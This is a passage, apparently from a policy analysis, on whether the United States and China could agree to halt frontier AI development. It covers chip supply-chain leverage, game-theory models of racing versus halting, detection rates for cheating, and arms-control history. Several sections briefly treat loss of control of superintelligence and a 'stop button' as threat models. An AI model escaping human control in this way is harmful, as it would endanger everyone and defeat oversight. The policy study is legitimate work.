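The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed MIRI's agreement, argues that a halt doesn't need every country. It bases this on the narrow supply chain for AI chips, which runs through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The fast memory these chips need is another bottleneck, since two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, dominate the market. A coalition that controlled these companies could refuse to supply outsiders.

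The coalition could also stop outsiders from renting its chips. Parties would check how customers used their supervised chips, so a project elsewhere couldn't train a model on them remotely. An outsider's existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. Parties would forbid their own citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research abroad. They would also offer new member states access to the coalition's computing power for safe uses.

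This argument is strong when applied to a country with no chip industry and few chips. Such a country might find better algorithms, but the MIRI team thinks it would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing power. The team also says that making the most advanced AI hardware outside the coalition would be "virtually impossible" if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies.

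With China outside, the coalition would keep TSMC, ASML and the memory makers, so it could still slow China down. But the United States already restricts China's access to much of this technology, and China has stayed within months of the frontier. A halt coalition could close loopholes and add the ban on outside help, but MIRI's supply controls would otherwise largely be a stricter version of a policy that hasn't stopped Chinese development. The MIRI team says China's attempt to copy each step of the supply chain is going slowly, but slow progress could be enough if a halt lasts decades.

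China could also weaken the controls on everyone else. It could sell Huawei chips to other holdouts, rent them computing power, or hire researchers whose work the halt had made illegal. The MIRI team worries about the hiring because relatively few people can advance the frontier. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to Qian. Of 100 such researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. But they stayed while American companies offered the best-paid work on the most advanced models, and a halt would end much of that work.

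The MIRI team doesn't claim its argument covers China, and says a halt by the leading country alone would most likely not be enough, because the runner-up would catch up and carry on. Without China, the coalition might gain several years if it could hold *s* very low and superintelligence is still some way off. That delay could be worth having, but it would not be a lasting halt.

### Other possible holdouts

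Open-weight models reduce *g* for every country. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it needs 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A small state could therefore start its own programme only months behind the frontier. Going further would require far more computing power, and other holdouts differ from China in their access to it.

Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates host data centres or want to, but they depend on imported chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates, except in deals involving only preapproved companies. It also disrupts Israeli chip designers that lack prior approval, because foreign factories now need a licence to ship the advanced chips made for them. Russia, Iran and North Korea are in the same restricted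 group as China but have no comparable AI industry. A coalition that included both the United States and China could probably keep *s* close to zero for all of these countries.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea matter mainly as suppliers. They would damage a halt most by selling chips, chipmaking machines or memory to a larger country that had not joined it, which in practice means China or the United States.

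### The United States as the holdout

If the United States were the holdout, American companies would keep advancing the frontier at close to their present speed. They have most of the world's computing power and, because they are ahead, little need to distil Chinese models.

China also has much less control over the supply of AI chips than the United States does. A coalition could slow American development only if Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea cut off a country that all of them rely on for security. Such a cutoff is possible in theory, since Nvidia needs TSMC's factories, but it is hard to imagine any of the three agreeing.

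A halt would therefore fail sooner and more surely if the United States refused to join than if China did. If China stopped alone while seven months behind the United States, and American companies continued at their old pace, the gap would grow by a month every month and reach 31 months after two years.

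## Whether both countries would gain from a mutual halt

A halt probably wouldn't last without both the United States and China, so each government would need its own reason to stop. Advocates say both have the same reason, which is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm the country that built it as much as its rival. Sceptics answer that a shared danger isn't enough, because even if both countries would be better off stopping, each might do better still by continuing in secret while the other stops. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help to work out when the sceptics are right.

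### The case for a shared interest

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a rival that rushes ahead on AI endangers everyone if it loses control of the AI, and may be able to dominate everyone if it keeps control. The paper proposes that states deter each other by threatening sabotage. A government that doubts it could deter its rival this way might prefer to give up its own project if its rival does the same.

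In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for a mutual halt from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous for the countries in it.

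A race to superintelligence is dangerous even before anyone builds it, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the other side's data centres while it still can. It might hold back if it didn't understand what was coming, but then it wouldn't be racing either. It might also hold back if the project stayed secret, though a project of this size would be very hard to hide. Finally, it might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but a race close enough to reassure both sides would leave no time for safety work.

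Even without a war, a system able to defeat the strongest armies would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. Its military advantage would depend on very fast progress, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. Fast progress leaves little time to develop methods of control. If the makers did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

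They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they address people who already accept the military premise. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through many economies, as electricity did, has less reason to race but also less reason to accept a halt.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Many people who favour racing agree that a race is bad for everyone. They disagree with Katzke and Futerman about what a country would do if it knew the other had stopped.

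In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built than that both did. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone, is for both to build. In an assurance game, each side would rather stop if the other stops, and build if the other builds. Both stopping and both building are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt their partner. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

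Politicians' remarks often fit both games. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). If China won't pause, the United States' best reply in either game is to race. The games differ in what the United States should do if China would pause, which Bessent's remark does not address.

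### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that safe superintelligence is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and nothing to the other, and that a catastrophe is worth −200 to each. A mutual halt is worth 60 to each, because both keep the AI they already have and neither has to fear the other's superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is *p* if one country builds alone and *q* if both race, and each is equally likely to win a race.

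| | China halts | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 60 each | US: −200*p*; China: 100 − 300*p* |
| **US builds** | US: 100 − 300*p*; China: −200*p* | 50 − 250*q* each |

A country that builds superintelligence alone gets 100 with probability 1 − *p* and −200 with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is 100 − 300*p*. The other country gets nothing if the outcome is safe and −200 if it isn't. In a race, each country has an even chance of winning, so a safe outcome gives each an average of 50. If the probability of an unsafe outcome in a race is *q*, each country's expected payoff is 50 − 250*q*.

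If one country halts, the other gets 60 by halting too and 100 − 300*p* by building. Building is better only if *p* is below 40/300, or about 0.13. If one country builds, the other gets −200*p* by halting and 50 − 250*q* by joining the race. Joining is better as long as *q* is below 0.2 + 0.8*p*.

In the first case, a race is no more dangerous than a single project, so *q* = *p*. If one country has already begun racing, the other does better to join than to stay out, unless catastrophe is certain. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *p* is below about 0.13 and in an assurance game if it is above that.

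If *p* is above 0.13 and *q* is above 0.2 + 0.8*p*, stopping is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so both governments would stop out of self-interest, without a bargain. *q* is plausibly higher than *p*, since competitors may skip safety work and a race could itself lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into fighting. But the difference would have to be large to meet the second condition. If a lone project carried a 20% risk, a race would have to carry more than 36%.

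| *p* | *q* | Both halt | Build alone | Halt alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 60 | 85 | −10 | 37.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 60 | 70 | −20 | 25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 60 | 40 | −40 | 0 | Assurance game |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 | 40 | −40 | −50 | Stopping is always best |

In the remaining case, a lone project is fairly safe but a race is very dangerous, such as when *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.3. Each country then wants to build only if the other doesn't. This is the game of chicken, in which the country that commits to building first has the advantage.

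In the assurance game, a country doesn't need to be certain that the other will halt. At *p* = *q* = 0.2, halting is the better choice if it believes there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other will halt. At *p* = *q* = 0.3, a 41% chance is enough. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the more both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, the less perfect verification has to be. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1, while a country that defects alone gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those numbers an 11% chance would be enough, but a government that valued restraint ten times as much as a race would need little persuading to halt.

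They also give an example in which a country still races. The United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if American leaders' views of the technology stayed the same.

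### Making cheating unprofitable

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a bargain can hold if cheaters are likely enough to get caught. At *p* = *q* = 0.1, a country that complies gets 60. One that cheats undetected gets 70, but if the other side finds out and resumes building, each gets 25. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 70 − 45*d* on average, which is less than 60 when *d* exceeds 10/45, or about 22%.

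The required detection rate depends on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. It is 53% at *p* = *q* = 0.05 and 80% if there is no risk at all. Detection must also come early enough for the other country to rejoin the race on equal terms.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) solves a more detailed game of this kind and gets a similar answer, 32%. In this game the countries also pay for monitoring, so neither will accept a system that costs it more than it gains from cooperating. If monitoring costs twice as much as Gan assumes, no agreement is possible from the start.

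A detection chance of 32% means that 68% of attempts to cheat would succeed. That chance would deter a government that weighs its gains and losses as in the model, but deterrence wouldn't stop one that tried anyway. MIRI's supporters, who think a single success would kill everyone, would presumably want a much higher chance of detection.

Gan also finds that an agreement gets harder to keep over time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that starts cheating in the second year needs less time to overtake the frozen frontier than one that cheats from the first day, and inspectors have less time to catch it. In Gan's example, cooperation on a planned 36-month pause can hold only until about month 19, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. A halt that also froze the stock of chips should last longer. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to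 survival and strategic control, so the months are only illustrative, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The same paper estimates an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. A 12-month mutual pause in which safety research continues would cut that to 27%, and a 24-month pause to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone as soon as one country finishes safely. If the other country's project continues and remains dangerous, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%. A temporary pause might therefore gain the two countries very little unless they also agree on what happens when it ends.

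### How other models reach different answers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. The model has no option to halt. Several teams compete, each with a randomly drawn skill level, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score wins, where the score is skill minus a safety level between 0 and 1. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. The model includes a measure of "enmity", which is how much a team minds another team winning safely, from not at all to as much as it would mind a disaster.

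More enmity always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, knowing more about skill can also raise the risk. For two teams with maximum enmity and skill levels between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both teams' skill. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. When enmity is low and skill matters little, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own skill, though knowing nothing is still the safest.

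The information in the model is about how capable each team is, while inspectors would look for forbidden work, so the model's result isn't an argument against inspecting a halt. But inspections could also reveal how capable each country is. If the halt then collapsed, each country would resume the race knowing how close its rival was, which is dangerous in this model.

Later models disagree about which game the countries are in, mostly because they make different assumptions. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries is certain to build human-level AI. The countries choose only whether to go at a normal pace or to speed up by spending less on managing risk, so the report is more relevant to a slowdown than to a halt. Countries tend to speed up when they value being first more than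 they fear the risks of haste. When the fear is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026), another RAND author, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a moratorium in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad losing control must be, compared with the value of a safe win, before stopping becomes rational. By their formulas, two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest will race if loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, where each does better to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races.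 Above 8.9, each will stop whatever the other does. If the countries are less sure who would win or whether anyone can build superintelligence, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one country is more capable, there is also a case in which it stops and the other keeps racing.

The worked example above, in which catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, is also an assurance game at a 15% risk. But in Roussel's model, after both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely. An indefinite halt would be worth less to them than such a pause. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

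*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, reduces the question to how bad doom is relative to how good winning is, with both measured against a world where nobody builds. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes an assurance game once the risk of doom exceeds 10%. The threshold is 1% if doom is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equal. In the example above, winning is 40 better than the halt and doom is 260 worse, so the threshold is 0.13.

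That threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be. Even a country that is terrified of losing has no reason to break an agreement that the other side is keeping, but it will want more assurance that the other side is keeping it. If a safe victory by the other side were worth -100 to the loser instead of 0, the confidence needed at a 20% risk would rise from 67% to 80%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes what can happen when that assurance is missing. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", countries race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, because they expect being second to be even worse. In the worked example, this region includes *p* = *q* = 0.3, where a race is worth −25 to each country but halting alone is worth −60. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change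 the payoffs. At that level of risk in the worked example, however, a pause could work without changing them, because a country that trusts the other to stop already gains by stopping.

### An argument from the party's survival

Models like these depend on what governments want. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argues that China's leaders have a reason to cooperate even without goodwill or trust, because the Chinese Communist Party's core interest is staying in power and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank believes the party probably sees American companies as the most likely source of such an AI, because they rush out models under pressure from competitors and investors, whereas the party thinks it has its own companies under control. Beijing should therefore want to know what Washington is doing about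 the risk.

The argument is plausible, and Katzke and Futerman give it some support. They warn that a small group could overpower its own government, which should worry a ruling party as well as a democracy. But the think tank is inferring what the party believes, and it uses that inference to support talks on pacing, a much smaller request than a halt.

A country that trusts its own AI more than its rival's could gain from a mutual halt and still be tempted to break it. Suppose Beijing puts the risk at 20% if an American company builds superintelligence and at 5% if a Chinese one does. Under the payoffs above, a mutual halt would be worth 60 to China, against 22.5 for a race that either side is equally likely to win. But if the United States stopped, China could get 85 by carrying on alone. Its fear of American AI is a reason to want the United States to stop, but it would want to stop too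 only if it feared its own AI enough. Otherwise, China would be tempted to cheat unless it put the chance of getting caught at about 40% or more. Americans who trust their own laboratories more than Chinese ones face the same temptation.

### Where the governments may not fit the models

The two governments may also disagree about the risk in general. If Washington puts it at 5% and Beijing at 20%, Washington is in a prisoner's dilemma and Beijing in an assurance game. Beijing would keep an agreement if it expected Washington to do the same, but Washington would keep it only if the chance of being caught cheating were above 53%. So the deal needs enough inspection to deter the less worried government from cheating. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks alike, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. Roussel's paper cites evidence that concern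 is growing, but this consists largely of open letters, American polls and the creation of government safety institutes, which are weak evidence of what Trump or Xi believes.

A government might also care more about winning than the example allows. If a mutual halt were worth only 40 to each country, because it would mean giving up cures and economic growth as well as power, both would prefer a race whenever the risk was below 4%, and better inspections wouldn't change that. MIRI replies that countries have paid far more to survive than it expects a halt to cost. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States over 40% of its annual GDP. But that comparison will persuade only a government that already thinks its survival is at stake.

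Some governments may care mainly about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. Under this definition, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so every country races. The formula leaves out catastrophe on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one. That is a claim about how leaders think, and incidents like those of July 2026 could change their thinking. If the claim is true, though, the prospects for a halt are poor, because no deal can benefit both sides when each counts the other's loss as fully its own gain.

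Finally, the people and companies that influence a country's decisions can have different interests from the country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues note that American parties compete for the presidency every four years, which can favour short-term choices over the country's long-term interest. The Center for American Progress describes a race among the companies inside each country alongside the race between the countries. A company's executives may gain a great deal from winning and would suffer only a small part of the harm from a disaster. One reader of the forum post observed that for an ageing decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly might mean the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. Someone who thinks that way may want to race at a level of risk that their country as a whole would refuse.

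## How the capability gap affects willingness to stop

In the worked example, each country had an even chance of winning a race. The United States is actually about seven months ahead, which presumably improves its odds. If it expected an 80% chance of winning and a 5% risk of catastrophe, it would do better in that example by racing than by halting with China. So a lead can weaken the leader's reasons to stop, but it also gives the leader time to stop without being overtaken, and it affects how the other side sees an offer to stop.

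### What a lead allows Washington to do

If China keeps its full pace, American companies could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before China caught up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants more time than that. He thinks an extra year or two spent on safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei also acknowledges that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

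Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from 14 May, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a 12-to-24-month lead by closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. It also argues that AI safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei's September essay likewise combines a slowdown with a lead "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

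The effective American lead may already be longer than seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. They distill American models, copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and buy similar training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If so, an American slowdown would slow China too, and Washington could regulate without an agreement. But the estimate concerns limits on companies' inputs and delayed releases, and American companies would still be advancing after those measures. Even a 24-month lead would cover only a tenth of the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for.

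These arguments show that the United States could accept the risks of stopping if it had a large lead, but not that it would choose to stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", as quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He treats the lead as a reason both to talk and to keep going, and he could make both arguments just as easily if it grew to two years.

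Anthropic also has a commercial interest in slowing its Chinese competitors. This affects how people in China hear its argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### How a pause looks from second place

On 4 June, three weeks after asking Washington to tighten its controls on China, Anthropic raised the possibility of a global pause. Five researchers examined its motives in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They point out that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, and that it said only vaguely that it was willing to slow its own work. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations.

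These researchers expect a pause to extend mainly Anthropic's own advantage, because new companies would find it harder to enter the market. They take much of this argument from American critics, including a technology analyst who asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition. They make a more limited point about countries, writing that corporate calls for a pause risk becoming instruments of geopolitical competition without government enforcement. They also think no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily.

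The Global Times, a tabloid under the Communist Party's main newspaper, was blunter about Amodei's September essay. It described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Some people outside China read the essay similarly. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, notes that a slowdown binding both countries would freeze the race while the United States is still ahead.

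The Chinese suspicion has some basis, since Amodei asks for both a slowdown and a larger American lead in the same essay. The suspicion is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to a formal offer from the US government, especially one without tighter chip controls. The US government has not made such an offer.

### Waiting to catch up

A country that expects to catch up soon has a reason to delay any agreement that would keep it behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China's belief that it can catch up complicates any talks on AI cooperation, according to VOA. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together for now.

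That belief has some basis. China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, and The Brussels Times argues that agreeing to a slowdown now would mean accepting a limit just as such advantages become clearer. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's market for AI servers in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%. But a large share of the Chinese market is weak evidence of how China compares with the rest of the world. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

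If that analysis is right, China's bargaining position is about to get worse, and it should want a deal soon. But its willingness to negotiate depends on what Beijing believes. Talks are least likely to succeed when both governments expect their positions to improve, because each thinks it will get better terms later. Anthropic tells Washington to expect a growing US lead if it tightens controls, while Chinese commentators describe a shrinking US lead. Either government might still agree early if it feared superintelligence more than it valued better terms.

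If the gap closed, neither country would have to accept second place, which should make equal terms easier to agree on. Fudan researchers writing about the May summit took Bessent's remarks as the first public American acknowledgement that China was a peer, and they treat this acknowledgement as a basis for dialogue.

But a small gap also makes cheating more dangerous. If a halt began with China seven months behind, a secret Chinese project that kept up the country's full former pace would take seven months to pass the frozen American models, and inspectors would have that long to find it. With no gap, the project would be ahead from the first day. China has no such margin now, since an American company that cheated would start from the frontier. As the gap closed, the United States would lose its margin and China still wouldn't have one, so both would need faster and more intrusive inspections.

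### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. Its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

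The Soviet Union proposed a draft convention with the reverse order: states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control. It also insisted on keeping its veto. In July, while the talks were under way, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

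This fits the claim that a country in second place will refuse an agreement that keeps it there. The plan required Soviet scientists to give up their independent programme at the start, while the Americans would keep their bombs through the transition and their knowledge permanently. Stalin had ordered a crash programme the previous year and had good reason to expect that waiting would improve his position.

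But the gap wasn't the only reason for the refusal. Stalin's government was extremely secretive and would probably have resisted foreign inspectors even if it had already had a bomb. Some historians think Baruch made refusal certain by insisting that no country could veto punishments, while others think Stalin would have rejected any plan. So the case shows that an offer from a country with a monopoly can fail, but not how much the monopoly contributed to the failure.

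### Parity and the strategic arms talks

The later history of the same two countries is a better test. In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, which rejected the proposal and quickly built more. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, the two countries had roughly equal numbers of land-based long-range missiles. In May 1972, they signed a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze their missile launchers.

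The Soviet Union therefore accepted a freeze once it had caught up, having refused one when it was far behind. This supports the view that a follower will wait until it catches up before agreeing to stop, which is a bad sign for a halt in the near future. It also suggests that parity needn't mean equality in everything. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers, compared with 1,054 for the United States, and more submarine missiles too. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead.

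Parity still may not have been the deciding factor. During the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both acquired reconnaissance satellites that could count missile silos without inspectors on the ground, so an agreement became much easier to check at about the same time as the gap closed. A gap also doesn't rule out every agreement. In 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons, the two countries agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. But that ban let both keep building and improving their arsenals, so it was more like a slowdown than a halt.

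AI also differs from missiles in ways that limit the comparison:

- SALT took 30 months to produce its first agreements, more than four times the present gap between American and Chinese models. The ranking on which negotiators based a deal could change before they finished.
- A country with enough missiles to survive an attack and strike back gains little from having more, so both sides could live with rough parity. If superintelligence gave a decisive advantage to whoever built it first, a lead of a few months could matter enormously.
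- Governments owned the missiles, whereas private companies build most frontier models and compete with others in their own country.

Beijing may also draw a different lesson from SALT. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow needed more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis to learn to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is one remark from an unnamed person, but it suggests that the model Americans are offering may look to their listeners like a prelude to collapse.

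### China's rule for nuclear cuts

China took no part in SALT, and its position on nuclear weapons may be a better guide to its view of unequal limits. It holds that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. In 1982 it told the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union should stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals in half, after which the other nuclear states could join in. When the first Trump administration pressed for three-way talks with Russia and China in 2020, a senior Chinese diplomat replied that China would gladly join once the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. In 2025 China had around 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia had several thousand each.

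Beijing could plausibly apply this rule to AI, though this is an inference. Under it, the United States would stop first because it has the most compute and the best models, and China would accept limits once the two were roughly level. Aguirre's plan, in which Washington pauses and then negotiates, would fit the rule better than MIRI's, in which both countries stop together.

A demand that the United States first come down to China's level would be easier to meet in AI than in nuclear weapons. The United States would have to dismantle thousands of warheads, but its AI companies would only have to pause development for about seven months. The risk is that China would catch up and keep going. Its nuclear record would not reassure US officials, since China roughly doubled its arsenal between 2020 and 2025 while maintaining that others should disarm first.

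### Terms that could offset the gap

Negotiators could offer China something to make up for its weaker position rather than wait for parity. For instance, unequal limits on compute could let China keep training larger models until it matched the frozen American frontier, and then stop. China would be behind for months rather than permanently.

The two governments would need to agree on when China had caught up. This could be hard, since DeepSeek's and the US government's estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 trailed differed by six months. Unequal limits also attract domestic opposition. After the Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States, the US Congress asked that any future treaty set equal levels.

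Keeping a country satisfied with the lower limit can be just as hard. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain and the United States each, partly in return for a ban on new fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 and left at the end of 1936. So a weaker country may accept a lower limit if the compensation is good enough, but perhaps not for the decades a halt might need to last.

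Another option is to give China access to existing American models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a comparable exchange, promising help with peaceful nuclear power to states that gave up the bomb. During a halt, Chinese hospitals and companies could use the best of these models on the same terms as American hospitals and companies.

The objection is that hackers can use the same models that hospitals use. Anthropic bars access from China and from companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies, according to Chhabra (2025), who testified to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf. Fudan University reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. Giving China access through a supervised service would be less risky than handing over the models,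 because Washington could withdraw access if China cheated, but that possibility would also make the access less valuable to Beijing.

Relief from chip controls would be a risky offer, though it looks like the most natural one because the controls are an American measure aimed at China. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. A halt also depends on limiting compute, and a secret project could use any chips sold as compensation. Negotiators could make secret use less likely by requiring the chips to stay in data centres open to inspection.

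Washington has been moving in the opposite direction. In September, the US trade representative said that export controls tied to national security were not negotiable in trade talks, according to The Korea Times. In November, Bessent got the new limits on remote access to chips hours before he left for Asia, where he was due to discuss AI risks with Chinese officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Congress is likely to add more controls, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

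Beijing may not value chip relief very highly either. In May, the Commerce Department reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Researchers at Fudan University explained that the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering, and that the US government would take a share of the revenue. They concluded that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s. Chinese companies may want American chips more than their government does, since some have smuggled them. An executive at a Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the impact of such supplies "huge, really huge".

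If no compensation is enough, Washington could try pressure. Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that because China won't accept permanent second place, the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. But China could respond by restricting the rare earths that American companies need for missiles and drones, and the American AI boom also relies on many data centre components from China, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV. Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after China retaliated, so Beijing has reason to doubt that he would carry out the threat.

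## What Chinese officials have said about AI risk and limits

Any of these offers would have to appeal to a few people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders can't check what those people privately think about AI, so their public statements are the best substitute. Chinese officials have warned about AI escaping human control since at least 2023, and advocates of a halt quote these warnings as a sign that Beijing would negotiate. Advocates less often quote the demands and conditions in the same speeches.

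### From the "stop button" to the Action Plan

At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, said that the world had to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and make sure people could "press the stop button at critical moments". He also called for testing throughout an AI system's life cycle. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects similar Chinese statements, quotes the speech at length.

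Zhang didn't say who would press the button or what would count as a critical moment. He may have meant only that an operator should be able to shut down a system that misbehaves. Many opponents of a halt also want that ability, and having it wouldn't commit China to stop developing better systems.

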